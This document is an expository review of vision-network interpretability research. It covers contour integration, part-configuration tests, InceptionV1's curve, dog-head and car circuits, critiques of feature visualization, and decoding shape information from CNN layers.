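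Half the participants saw dots and the other half saw segments. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of noise, and the participant then chose one of the 12 categories. The sequence began with the images that had the fewest elements and ended with complete contours and colour photographs, so participants could have learned the objects from earlier images. To check this, the researchers showed ten other people only the fullest fragmented images, the contours and the photographs. These people did as well on the fragmented images as the original group.

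The researchers tested the networks in two ways. Some had to answer with their original ImageNet classes, grouped into the 12 categories. For the main analysis, the networks' layers stayed fixed and a new linear classifier learned the task from 120 fragmented images at each level. Lonnqvist and colleagues summarised accuracy with formulas in which it grows with the logarithm of the number of elements. For people, the formula is $0.29\ln x-0.51$, where $x$ is the percentage of elements shown. These are the values that the formulas give:

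| Elements shown | People | Pretrained networks, original classes | Pretrained networks, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Chance accuracy is 8.3%. Without extra training, most networks failed almost completely, although they recognised the unbroken contours and the photographs well. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that with 35% of the elements the networks were barely above chance even with a new classifier, but their own formula gives an accuracy of around 35%. From the sparsest to the fullest images, accuracy rises by about 62 percentage points for people and about 19 for the networks with a new classifier.

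Some networks did much better than the average. The best one with a new classifier averaged 55% over all conditions, including contours and photographs, compared with 59% for people. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without extra training. Training set size was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81, and the best results came from networks trained on billions of images. CNNs and transformers trained only on ImageNet performed about equally well, at 32% and 31%.

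To test whether the networks joined the fragments, Lonnqvist and colleagues calculated an integration bias, the accuracy on segments minus the accuracy on dots. Unlike a dot, a segment points towards the next one along the contour, so the difference measures how much direction helps. People were considerably more accurate with segments than with dots. The networks were also more accurate with segments, but by a smaller margin, which grew with the size of the training set.

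The researchers argue that contour integration explains why some networks perform more like people. Part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, because a network that fails on everything cannot show a difference between segments and dots. Integration bias also correlated at 0.67 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so it may just be a sign of a better network.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Researchers trained small ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them. The networks became better at recognizing fragmented objects and slightly worse at recognizing colour photographs. They also showed a stronger shape bias on cue-conflict images than a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Adding complete contours to the training photographs had almost no such effect, so removing texture was apparently not enough.

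Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration leads to shape bias. But training on dots alone also raised shape bias above that of the stylized network, and dots have no direction, which the paper's measure of integration depends on. The successful training sets all require the network to relate separate elements across gaps, whether or not those elements point along the contour. The gap between two dots may be much smaller than an object, so a network could learn to recognise the handle of a pan by relating nearby dots, without representing the whole pan.

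### Whole animals or wider windows

The same uncertainty applies to the anagrams. Solving them requires more than evidence from inside the pieces, but not necessarily a representation of the whole animal. A hypothetical BagNet with windows 130 pixels wide could cover four pieces at once. Some of its windows would contain a wolf's head in one arrangement and an elephant's trunk between two ears in the other. The network could then name both animals without detecting whether the head was attached to a body.

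The anagram results do not exclude such a network. The BagNet results show only that windows of up to 33 pixels were not enough, and the attention experiment involves distances only slightly larger. ResNet-50 solved only 12 pairs even though its window can cover the entire picture, so a wide window is not sufficient either. Most plausibly, the best networks recognise larger configurations than ResNet-50 does, perhaps the size of a head or a torso. It is still unclear whether they also represent how the head and torso fit together.

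One way to test this would be to train a series of BagNets with windows from 33 pixels up to the full image, on the same large datasets as the best networks, and measure the configural shape score at each width. If the score stopped rising at around 130 pixels, large parts would be enough. Limiting attention in a transformer to two grid steps per layer would not work as a substitute, because information could still travel 24 steps over 12 layers, which is more than the width of the grid. The experimenter would have to confine attention to separate regions, as one of the transformers in *PatchCURE* does.

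A better test for existing networks would be to reassemble photographs from large, intact parts. An experimenter could cut out a wolf's hindquarters and add another wolf's, once in the right place and once above the shoulders. Both pictures would contain the same parts, and the experimenter could make their artificial seams equally long. A network that counts large parts would give "wolf" about the same logit for both pictures, while one that represents the whole animal should give it a lower logit when the hindquarters are in the wrong place.

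## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Tests with scrambled photographs, cue conflicts and anagrams change the image and compare the network's outputs. Researchers can also read the weights to work out what the network computes. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues did this in 2020 and 2021 for ten units that detect curves in InceptionV1. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, favoured texture in the cue-conflict experiment.

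### Why curves

The project began with a disagreement about whether networks contain meaningful features at all. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes some researchers who report units for eyes, heads and cars, and others who suspect that networks mainly use texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) counts the texture-bias paper by Geirhos and colleagues among the sceptical work. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because researchers can easily mistake a texture detector for an object detector when its responses correlate with the object.

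Curves were a good place to test this. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer of an image classifier detects edges, but many researchers doubted the reports of face and ear detectors. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw, so researchers can generate thousands of them with any radius and orientation, which would be much harder with dog heads. And because the curve detectors are only a few layers from the input, the researchers could trace every connection back to the pixels.

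InceptionV1 developed curve detectors even though it was trained only to predict ImageNet labels. The researchers expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them.

### What makes the ten units respond

The curve detectors are in layer 3b, which has 480 units. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each is tuned to one orientation, so one unit responds to arcs that bulge upwards and another to arcs that bulge to the left. Together they cover roughly the full range of orientations.

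Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that these units detect curves. Four concern the images that activate the units, and three concern the weights.

One method, feature visualization, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a unit responds as strongly as possible. For these units the result was always a curve, even when the researchers set the program to favor varied images. This is evidence that curves cause the units to respond, because the program adds only what raises the response. But the method covers only the strongest responses, and a unit could behave differently when it is weakly active.

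The researchers examined how one unit, 3b:379, responds to ImageNet photographs. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the unit's average value is about −200, so it is active in only about 11% of cases. Strong responses are far rarer than weak ones. The strongest responses came from curves in the unit's preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly tilted or interrupted. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or from images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

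To check this impression, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He drew equal numbers from each band of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. The labels matched the activations well at the top of the range, but he labelled many images that activated the unit weakly as unrelated.

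Some of those images contained faint curves that he had missed. After hundreds of pictures he had begun to see afterimages, and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. The researchers found the missed curves by visualising which units in the previous layer had contributed to the response. They suggest that 3b:379 may detect curves better than a person does. However, this check is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. Many of the contributing units detect small curves and lines themselves, so the visualisation would tend to show curves even if the photograph had none.

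Counting images gives a misleading picture of a unit that is rarely very active, so the researchers also weighted each response by its size. If $p(a)$ is the share of cases in which the unit has activation $a$, the expected activation is

$$E[a]=\sum_a a\,p(a).$$

A unit's expected activation weights each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 in one case out of 1,000 therefore contributes 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, the same as an activation of 10 in 50 cases out of 1,000 (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the expected activation. The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. They could be right, but the labels came from a single person, and 45% is a large share to attribute to error.

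The labels also support the claim that a strong response nearly always means there is a curve. They give weaker support to the claim that a curve nearly always produces a strong response, because most of the images that would count as curves fall in the range where the unit is weakly active or silent. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, which become important when nearly all photographs are in that range.

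Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, since the experimenter knows their exact radius and orientation. Some of these drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. The units responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, as expected, since a tight arc contains more directions than a nearly straight one. They responded to curves of many radii and weakly to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius.

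Given that tolerance, the units might detect any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines and gradually rounded them. The units responded more strongly as the corners became rounder. Filling in the curve or changing its colour made little difference.

The remaining behavioural test compares the units with one another. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. The units therefore detect rotated versions of the same feature.

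### How the network builds a curve from edges

The weights show how these responses come about. Curve detection takes five convolutional layers, with two pooling layers among them. The table applies Araujo and colleagues' formula to the widest path through these layers and lists the units that matter for curves:

| Layer | Filter width | Product of earlier strides | Added width | Receptive field | Relevant units |
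|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 pixels | Edges |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 pixels | – |
| Second convolution | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 pixels | Edges, whichever side is darker |
| Third convolution | 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 pixels | Short lines, tiny curves |
| Pooling | 3 | 4 | 8 | 27 pixels | – |
| Layer 3a | 5 | 8 | 32 | 59 pixels | Lines, early curves |
| Layer 3b | 5 | 8 | 32 | 91 pixels | Curves |

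The first layer's edge filters mostly come in opposite pairs, one for edges dark on the left and one for edges dark on the right. The second convolution combines such pairs, so its units respond to either kind of edge and are less sensitive to its exact position. The third convolution joins neighbouring edges into short lines and tiny curves, and layer 3a combines those into detectors for longer lines and early curve detectors.

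A curve detector in layer 3b gets most of its input from these lines and early curves. If $h_j(p)$ is the response of unit $j$ in layer 3a at position $p$, the value of the curve detector before negative values become zero is

$$z(p)=b+\sum_j\sum_{\delta}W_j(\delta)\,h_j(p+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ runs over the 25 offsets of a 5 by 5 grid and $b$ is a constant. For each input unit $j$, the weights $W_j$ therefore form a small picture. If $j$ is an early curve detector with the same orientation as the later one, the large positive weights in this picture trace out the curve itself. At each point along the arc, a short curve that lies along the tangent raises the total. If $j$ has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

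A simplified detector shows why it needs both signs. Suppose it has five points along its arc, with a weight of 2 at each point for early curves in the same orientation and −2 for those in the opposite orientation:

| Hypothetical image | Same-orientation input | Opposite-orientation input | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 1 at all five points | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Curve turned upside down, touching the arc once | 0 | 1 at one point | −2 | 0 |
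| Straight edge along the middle of the arc | 0.4 at three points | 0.4 at three points | 0 | 0 |
| Texture of small arcs in all directions | 0.5 at all five points | 0.5 at all five points | 0 | 0 |

The negative weights keep the detector from responding to the straight edge or the texture. Without them, the straight edge would produce a response of 2.4 and the texture a response of 5, half the response to a real curve. The real units still respond weakly to straight edges, partly because line detectors also excite them.

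The early curve detectors in layer 3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, a side effect the researchers call an echo. The detectors in 3b have no echoes, probably because the negative weights let input from the opposite orientation suppress them.

The displayed weights approximate the ones that InceptionV1 uses. In this part of the network, a 1-by-1 convolution first compresses the 3a responses into a smaller set of numbers, and the 5-by-5 filters then operate on those. Multiplying the two sets of weights together produces pictures that are easy to read, but it ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

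Later layers use the curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, including circles, spirals and three-dimensional forms. This is also evidence that the units detect curves, since it would be odd for a circle detector to rely on units that detected something else. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the same pattern of weights at three scales. The pattern combines tiny curves into small circles and large curves into large circles, and a related pattern combines curves that face away from a common centre.

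Units are harder to name in layer 4a, which follows 3b. Unit 4a:406 appeared to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. It turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the researchers describe it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They acknowledge that distinguishing shapes from objects at this stage is a matter of judgement.

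### Rotated copies and rotated weights

The ten detectors would be tedious to explain one at a time. Fortunately, their weights are approximately rotated copies of one another. This is an example of equivariance, which means that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x).$$

Here $x$ is a patch of an image, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten detectors' responses, and $g$ is a rotation. If the detectors were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the patch by 36 degrees would move each response one place along the list without changing its value.

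The same symmetry appears in the connections. If $T$ rotates both an early curve detector $a$ and a later one $b$ by the same angle, the weights between them stay the same apart from being rotated:

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

Only the relative orientation of the two detectors matters. Ten early and ten late detectors would form 100 pairs, each with its own grid of weights, but a reader who knows the grids for the ten possible differences in angle can work out the rest. This is a large part of why so many weights can be described briefly.

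The published diagrams make the symmetry look tidier than it is. For their main example, Olah and colleagues chose four curve detectors 90 degrees apart because those had clean weights and even spacing. They also point out that some families are missing rotated copies.

They then trained a network with the symmetry built in, requiring half the units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond identically at every rotation. Curve detectors formed again, along with rotated families for boundaries and for the direction of fur. The researchers regard this as a successful prediction, and it suggests that the curve family is more than a pattern they imposed on one network. However, the new network had what they call "abysmal test accuracy", so it offers no evidence that curve detectors make a classifier accurate.

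### Setting the weights by hand

An explanation of a network's weights can be plausible but wrong, so a stricter test is to build a working detector from it. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, from edges to curves. He followed the algorithm the researchers had inferred, without copying InceptionV1's weights. The resulting network has about 50,000 parameters.

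*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made curve detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The two sets had similar response patterns, and the paper describes the artificial detectors as an approximation of the natural ones. The hand-made detectors handled colours and textures less well.

This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main mechanism. Composing edges into lines, lines into small curves and small curves into large ones is enough to produce a family of detectors tuned to different orientations, and the network's largest weights are arranged the same way.

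The Python copy of the curve detectors is less informative about how InceptionV1 finds curves in photographs. A black arc on a plain background has no competing textures, whereas the rim of a cup may be blurred, patterned or partly the same colour as the table. The natural detectors handle such cases better, evidently through weights that the Python program leaves out. Comparing the two on photographs would be a harder test of how complete the explanation is, because their responses could differ most there.

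### Small weights, fragile responses and combing

Olah and colleagues write that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Each may be unimportant, but many small contributions can add up. These weights may also explain some of the 45% of expected activation that came from images without an obvious curve.

Later researchers have tried to separate important weights from the rest automatically. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) presents a method that scores the connections leading to a chosen unit and removes the least important ones, leaving a sparse circuit that still computes the unit's response. The method can produce diagrams like those for the curve detectors by removing whole filter grids. It could also help settle what the small weights do. If removing them leaves the response to photographs intact, they were mostly noise.

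The detectors tolerate large differences in radius and colour, but changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice can shift their response by several standard deviations. The idealised algorithm's response would change smoothly, so something else must contribute. The researchers find the same sensitivity in other families, as early as the second layer.

A further puzzle is that short lines perpendicular to the curve make the detectors respond more strongly. The researchers call this combing, because the optimal images look like a curve with the teeth of a comb. It occurs in other networks too, including some trained to recognise places. They have several possible explanations:

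- Many curves in photographs have such lines, for example the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock.
- Perpendicular lines may stand out more clearly from the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a by-product of a convenient way to build the circuit.
- The network may use the detectors partly to recognise fur.

The last possibility matters for the dispute about texture. If it is right, units that detect a shape also help the network identify a surface, so finding a shape detector would not guarantee that the network uses it to recognise shapes. The researchers do not favour any of the explanations.

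### The missing curve detectors

The ten detectors are unevenly spaced in orientation, with two large gaps among the curves that face roughly upwards and smaller gaps on the opposite side. The network can still respond to curves in some of these gaps because layer 3b also contains double curve detectors, units that respond to curves in two very different directions. A unit that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such units may result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them.

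If so, the missing detectors might exist as combinations of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a layer's activations into more numerous features. It approximates the list of activations $x$ at one position as

$$x\simeq b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present. During training, a penalty on the $f_i$ keeps most of them at or near zero, so that only a few features explain any one position. For layer 3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as units and considered only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. She trained the autoencoder on five billion activations and gave more weight to positions with strong responses, since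 most positions show little activity.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to drawn curves in several orientations for which no single unit existed. InceptionV1 therefore seems to represent curves more evenly across orientations than its individual units do. Even a perfect explanation of each of the ten units would miss part of what the layer encodes about curves.

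Gorton also examined a double curve detector, which the autoencoder split into two features for single curves and one that still responded to both. When she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties, the double feature's maximum response fell and those of the single features rose. This fits her earlier suspicion that the double feature was an error of the autoencoder. But it also means that the split depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and there is no obvious way to tell which setting matches the features the network itself uses.

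Gorton describes the paper as "a very early report" and presents selected examples instead of a systematic count. The evidence for the new features comes from the images that activate them. A feature can fill a gap in such a plot even if later layers don't use that mixture of units. To check whether they do, one would have to trace the features forward to the units that depend on them. Gorton also found that a PyTorch version of InceptionV1 from a popular library had slightly different normalization layers from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly and makes such work harder to repeat.

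### A precise algorithm with a local view

The largest possible receptive field in layer 3b is 91 pixels wide, which covers about two fifths of the width and a sixth of the area of a 224 by 224 pixel image. Luo and colleagues found that pixels have less influence towards the edge of a receptive field, so the effective area is even smaller.

A curve detector's 91-pixel window therefore cannot contain most objects whole unless they are small in the picture. It is also too small for a complete circle of the size the detector is tuned to, which has a radius of 60 pixels and so is 120 pixels wide. An arc of that circle that crosses the window from side to side covers about 99 degrees, a little more than a quarter of the circle. The detector would give the same response to a piece of a wheel, a plate or a clock as to an isolated arc.

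A curve detector's response nonetheless depends on how the small curves inside its window are arranged. Each has to lie in the right place with the right orientation, so shuffling them would destroy the response. This rules out the strongest version of the sceptics' view, that CNNs detect only texture, but it is compatible with a bag of local features. A hypothetical classifier could average each detector's response over the 784 positions in layer 3b's 28 by 28 grid. These averages would measure how much curvature there was in each direction but not whether the arcs formed a circle, so a clock face and the same arcs scattered over the image would produce nearly the same values.

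BagNet-33 could not contain such a large detector, because its windows have less than a seventh of the area. It could contain the tiny curve detectors of the third convolution, which need only 19-pixel windows. A BagNet with 91-pixel windows could contain the whole circuit.

Curve detectors and reliance on local evidence also occur together in practice. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, though they call this evidence anecdotal because they did not compare the circuits in detail. Brendel and Bethge's best evidence of local summation is for VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. A network with excellent curve detectors can still classify images by texture when shape and texture conflict, as InceptionV1 does. Later layers may give the curves little weight. Mummadi and colleagues suggested something similar when they raised a network's shape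 bias by retraining only the scale and shift of its feature maps.

Global structure would have to come from how later layers use the curves. By the same formula, the pooling layer after 3b widens the receptive field to 107 pixels, and the 5-by-5 filters of layer 4a widen it to 171. A unit in 4a can combine curves from all sides of a large circle, so the curve detectors' small receptive fields do not limit the rest of the network to local evidence.

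### How much accuracy depends on the curve detectors

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how much accuracy InceptionV1 would lose without its curve detectors. Olah's slides describe an experiment that removed a detector of right-facing heads and necks, but none that removed curve detectors. By Olah's estimate, he and his colleagues understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well by 2020. The curve study covers ten units, about a thousandth of the total.

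A simple test would be to set the ten curve detectors to zero, run the network on the ImageNet validation images, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing ten other units in the same layer. Repeating this on silhouettes and cue-conflict images would show whether the curve detectors matter more when shape is the only reliable cue.

A small loss could mean that the network hardly uses curves, or that the double curve detectors and the units behind Gorton's additional features made up for the missing ones. Removing the curve directions found by a sparse autoencoder, as well as the ten units, would address this problem. A large loss might come partly from giving later layers combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Replacing the responses with those from other photographs, instead of zeros, would reduce this effect.

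The claimed algorithm also needs its own causal test. *Image Model Interpretability*, an undated list of open research problems, proposes testing the algorithm with causal scrubbing. Researchers replace every activation that is irrelevant under their explanation with one from a different input, then check whether the behaviour stays the same. If the explanation of the curve circuit is complete, a detector should respond almost as before when only the lines and early curves along its tangent keep their original values. According to the list, extending the method to images would take considerable conceptual work.

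## Dog-head and car detectors, and shape information the output does not use

Curve detectors respond to small windows of the image, so they cannot show whether a network recognises whole objects, which sceptics had doubted. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues mention the papers on texture and local structure, as well as others arguing that interpretable features matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread units that seemed meaningful. They found many of these papers nuanced, but press articles had taken up stronger versions of the claims, and the belief that networks understand nothing beyond texture seemed quite common.

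Part of the trouble was a lack of clear language for telling object detectors from texture detectors. Almost every photograph of a dog also shows fur, so a unit that detects fur and a unit that detects a dog's body would respond to nearly the same pictures.

### Head, snout or fur

Unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 responds strongly to photographs of dog heads. Olah used it in his slides to show that such a response is weak evidence that the unit detects dog heads, since it might instead detect a snout anywhere in a large window, or a type of fur found only on the head. The window is 235 pixels wide, slightly wider than the picture, because the 5-by-5 filters of layer 4b add 64 pixels to the 171 of layer 4a.

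Olah answered the question with feature visualization. The optimised image combined a snout, eyes and fur in what he calls a global structure. If the unit detected only snouts, adding eyes would not increase its activation, so the image is good evidence against the two simpler explanations.

The optimised image is weaker evidence that the arrangement matters. A unit that added up evidence for eyes, snout and fur, wherever they lay in its window, would also lead the program to draw all three. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a detector that responds to dog heads in any pose, and note that the geometry of its optimised image is impossible. They still consider the image informative, but one would also expect an impossible head from a unit that ignores arrangement. They suggest testing such units on a three-dimensional model of a dog's head seen from different angles. Moving the model's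 eyes below its snout would directly test whether the arrangement matters.

### Left-facing and right-facing heads

The weights are better evidence, because a convolution has a separate weight for every relative position of its inputs. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these units across four layers. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. It then combines the pathways into units that respond to a head facing either way, a pattern the researchers call "unioning over cases".

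A simplified version shows what the mutual inhibition does. Let $l$ be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and $r$ the evidence for a right-facing one. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence and sets negative values to zero, the combined unit responds with

$$u=\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)=|l-r|.$$

A clear left-facing head with $l=1$ and $r=0$ gives a response of 1. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout with $l=r=0.6$ supports both directions equally and gives a response of 0, even though it contains all the right parts. Olah and colleagues say that the circuit has some properties of an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

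They were surprised that training had produced such a circuit, because the network could have recognised heads in any pose much more simply by responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. That solution is essentially a bag of local features.

The two pathways alone do not prove that the network uses the arrangement of whole parts, because a snout in profile looks different from its mirror image and a unit could tell left from right by that alone. The units for a head with a neck are more convincing, because their weights detect the head only on the correct side. The anagram experiments left open whether networks represent how large parts fit together, and these units are evidence that InceptionV1 does for at least one pair of parts. The weights of the final combining step also depend on position. The areas that excite the combined unit extend in different directions for the two poses, so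 that the snouts meet at the same point.

The circuit is less strict than the formula. Olah and colleagues mention that parts of heads also influence the later detectors through more direct connections, which bypass the left and right pathways. A jumble of parts could therefore still produce some response, but the diagrams alone don't show how strong it would be.

### Windows above, wheels below

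InceptionV1 has a unit in layer 4c that detects cars. Its weights favour car windows near the top of the filter and wheels near the bottom. Neighbouring positions at this depth are 16 pixels apart in the image, so the top and bottom rows of a 5-by-5 filter are 64 pixels apart.

Suppose a simplified car detector has a weight of 2 for every window in the top row and for every wheel in the bottom row, and a constant of −4:

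| Hypothetical image | Windows in top row | Wheels in bottom row | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from the side | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Upside-down car, filter aligned with its window | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Upside-down car, filter aligned with its wheels | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Five loose wheels in a row | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The first three rows show how fixed weights can make a unit depend on how parts are arranged. An upside-down car has the same window and wheels as an upright one, but no placement of the filter puts both parts in the right rows. A classifier that counted windows and wheels over the whole image would give both cars the same score.

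The last row is a version of the thought experiment that Brendel and Bethge used against bag-of-features models. The simplified detector responds more strongly to five wheels than to a car because it still adds up evidence within its filter. Inhibition from other units could prevent this in the real network, but position-dependent weights do not guarantee that a unit needs every part to be present before it responds.

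Olah and colleagues found a unit dedicated to detecting cars, but no equally pure car detector in the next layer. There, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. They regard this as an example of superposition. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can then distinguish them by the combination of active units.

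### Removing a detector

If the network uses these units to classify images, removing one should cause predictable mistakes. Olah reports that removing the detector of right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This result connects a unit that depends on arrangement to the network's final answer, which the weights of a single circuit cannot do.

The slides give no error rate, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the unit. Mirroring the same photographs would be a natural control. The mirrored animals have the same fur and background, so if the network still classified them correctly, a loss of texture information could not explain the errors on the originals. Even then, the removed unit might distinguish the two directions by a local cue, such as the outline of a snout.

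These circuits are compatible with the texture bias. GoogLeNet, which has the same architecture, had a shape bias of only 31.2% in the cue-conflict experiment. It is unclear whether that experiment used the same trained weights as the circuits research. This could matter, because different implementations of AlexNet had quite different shape biases, and Gorton found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 behaved differently from the original. Running the cue-conflict images through the copy with the known circuits would show whether it also has a texture bias. It would also show whether the dog-head units stay active when a dog's outline has the texture of a clock, and how the later layers override them.

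### Chosen examples and mixed units

Olah and colleagues chose the dog and car circuits because they considered them illustrative, so the circuits cannot show how common such mechanisms are. Olah estimated that about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units were well understood, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The share in the later layers, where object detectors would be most important, must therefore have been below 30%.

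Many of the remaining units may not have a single meaning. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces all three, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property they share. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible relationships, which cannot be considered separately. Mixed units also make the editing experiment harder to interpret, because removing one removes everything it detects.

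Even a unit with a clear meaning may be hard to classify as a texture detector or a shape detector. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other. They seem to help the network find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. They use a difference in texture to locate a contour, so they provide information about both texture and shape.

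### Doubts about feature visualization

Olah's team often labels units with optimised images, and it needs to know what the units detect before it can interpret the weights between them. A misleading image could therefore cause the team to misread the whole circuit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested how far researchers can rely on these images. Robert Geirhos and Wieland Brendel worked on both this paper and the earlier texture-bias paper.

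They first built a network that deceives the method. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier gives $E=1$ for natural photographs and $E=0$ for the synthetic images that occur during feature visualization. With a large constant $k$, two further units and their sum can then be written as

$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C.$$

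For a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the new unit responds to feathers. During feature visualization, $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the optimised image shows a doughnut. The researchers used this method to scramble the visualizations for the entire last layer of InceptionV1, and a variant to make units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

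A second method added filters to a ResNet-50. These filters were inactive on natural images but responded to the much stronger activations that feature visualization produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and accuracy did not change.

Olah and colleagues found the dog circuit in an unmodified network, so these demonstrations prove only that optimised images can be unrelated to a unit's ordinary behaviour. The researchers also looked for a similar problem in an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated images for units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared the activations these images caused with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two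 thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations from an optimised cat image differed from those of a cat photograph about as much as the activations from a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The test compares whole layers, though, and most units in a layer have little to do with any one class. A photograph has natural lighting and a background, which the optimised image lacks, so the overall activation patterns could differ even if both images activated the few units that matter for cats. The test also concerns the final class units, whereas the images used to interpret the dog circuit are for units in the middle of the network. A more informative test would check whether an optimised dog head and a real one excite 4b:409 through the same large weights.

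The paper's third argument is mathematical. An ideal optimised image shows where a unit's response $f$ is highest, and a similar procedure shows where it is lowest. Without further knowledge of $f$, the best guarantee for any other image comes from guessing halfway between the two extremes, with an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

For any prediction method, there is a possible function with the same two extreme images on which the method does no better than this. For example, two units could have the same optimised dog head, while one responded to every photograph of a dog and the other to none. The proof still applies if the function is known to be a neural network, or even to be monotonic. The image alone can therefore never rule out a unit that responds to no photographs of dogs, but this is a worst-case result and does not mean that optimised images are usually misleading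 in trained networks.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them. Like Olah and colleagues before them, they also recommend always combining visualizations with photographs that activate the unit, though they warn that an adversary can manipulate such photographs too. The case for the dog and car circuits is still reasonable, because photographs, weights and an edit agree with the optimised images. But the evidence that 4b:409 detects a global structure rather than a collection of parts relies heavily on the optimised image, the least secure of these four kinds of evidence.

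### Shape information before the final classifier

Instead of interpreting units one by one, a researcher can ask how much information a whole layer contains. Hermann and colleagues froze the layers of an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained with centre crops, and passed cue-conflict images through them. They then trained a linear classifier to name the shape from a layer's activations, and another to name the texture. Chance accuracy is 6.25%. The table compares accuracy at the last convolutional stage with how often the complete networks gave each answer:

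| Network | Shape decoded | Shape answers | Texture decoded | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 19.3% | 65.6% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 16.3% | 80.9% | 41.1% |

Both networks contain much more information about shape than their outputs suggest. In AlexNet, shape is easier to decode than texture, even though the network's output depends more on texture.

A network can encode shape and still classify by texture because its final classifier can give texture more weight. Let $s$ be the shape evidence and $t$ the texture evidence, with positive values for "cat" and negative ones for "elephant". Suppose the network outputs "cat" when $s+3t$ is positive and "elephant" when it is negative. In an ordinary cat photograph, both values are 1 and the sum is 4. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, $s$ is 1 and $t$ is −1, so the sum is −2 and the output is "elephant".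 A new classifier that used only $s$ would identify the shape correctly from the same activations.

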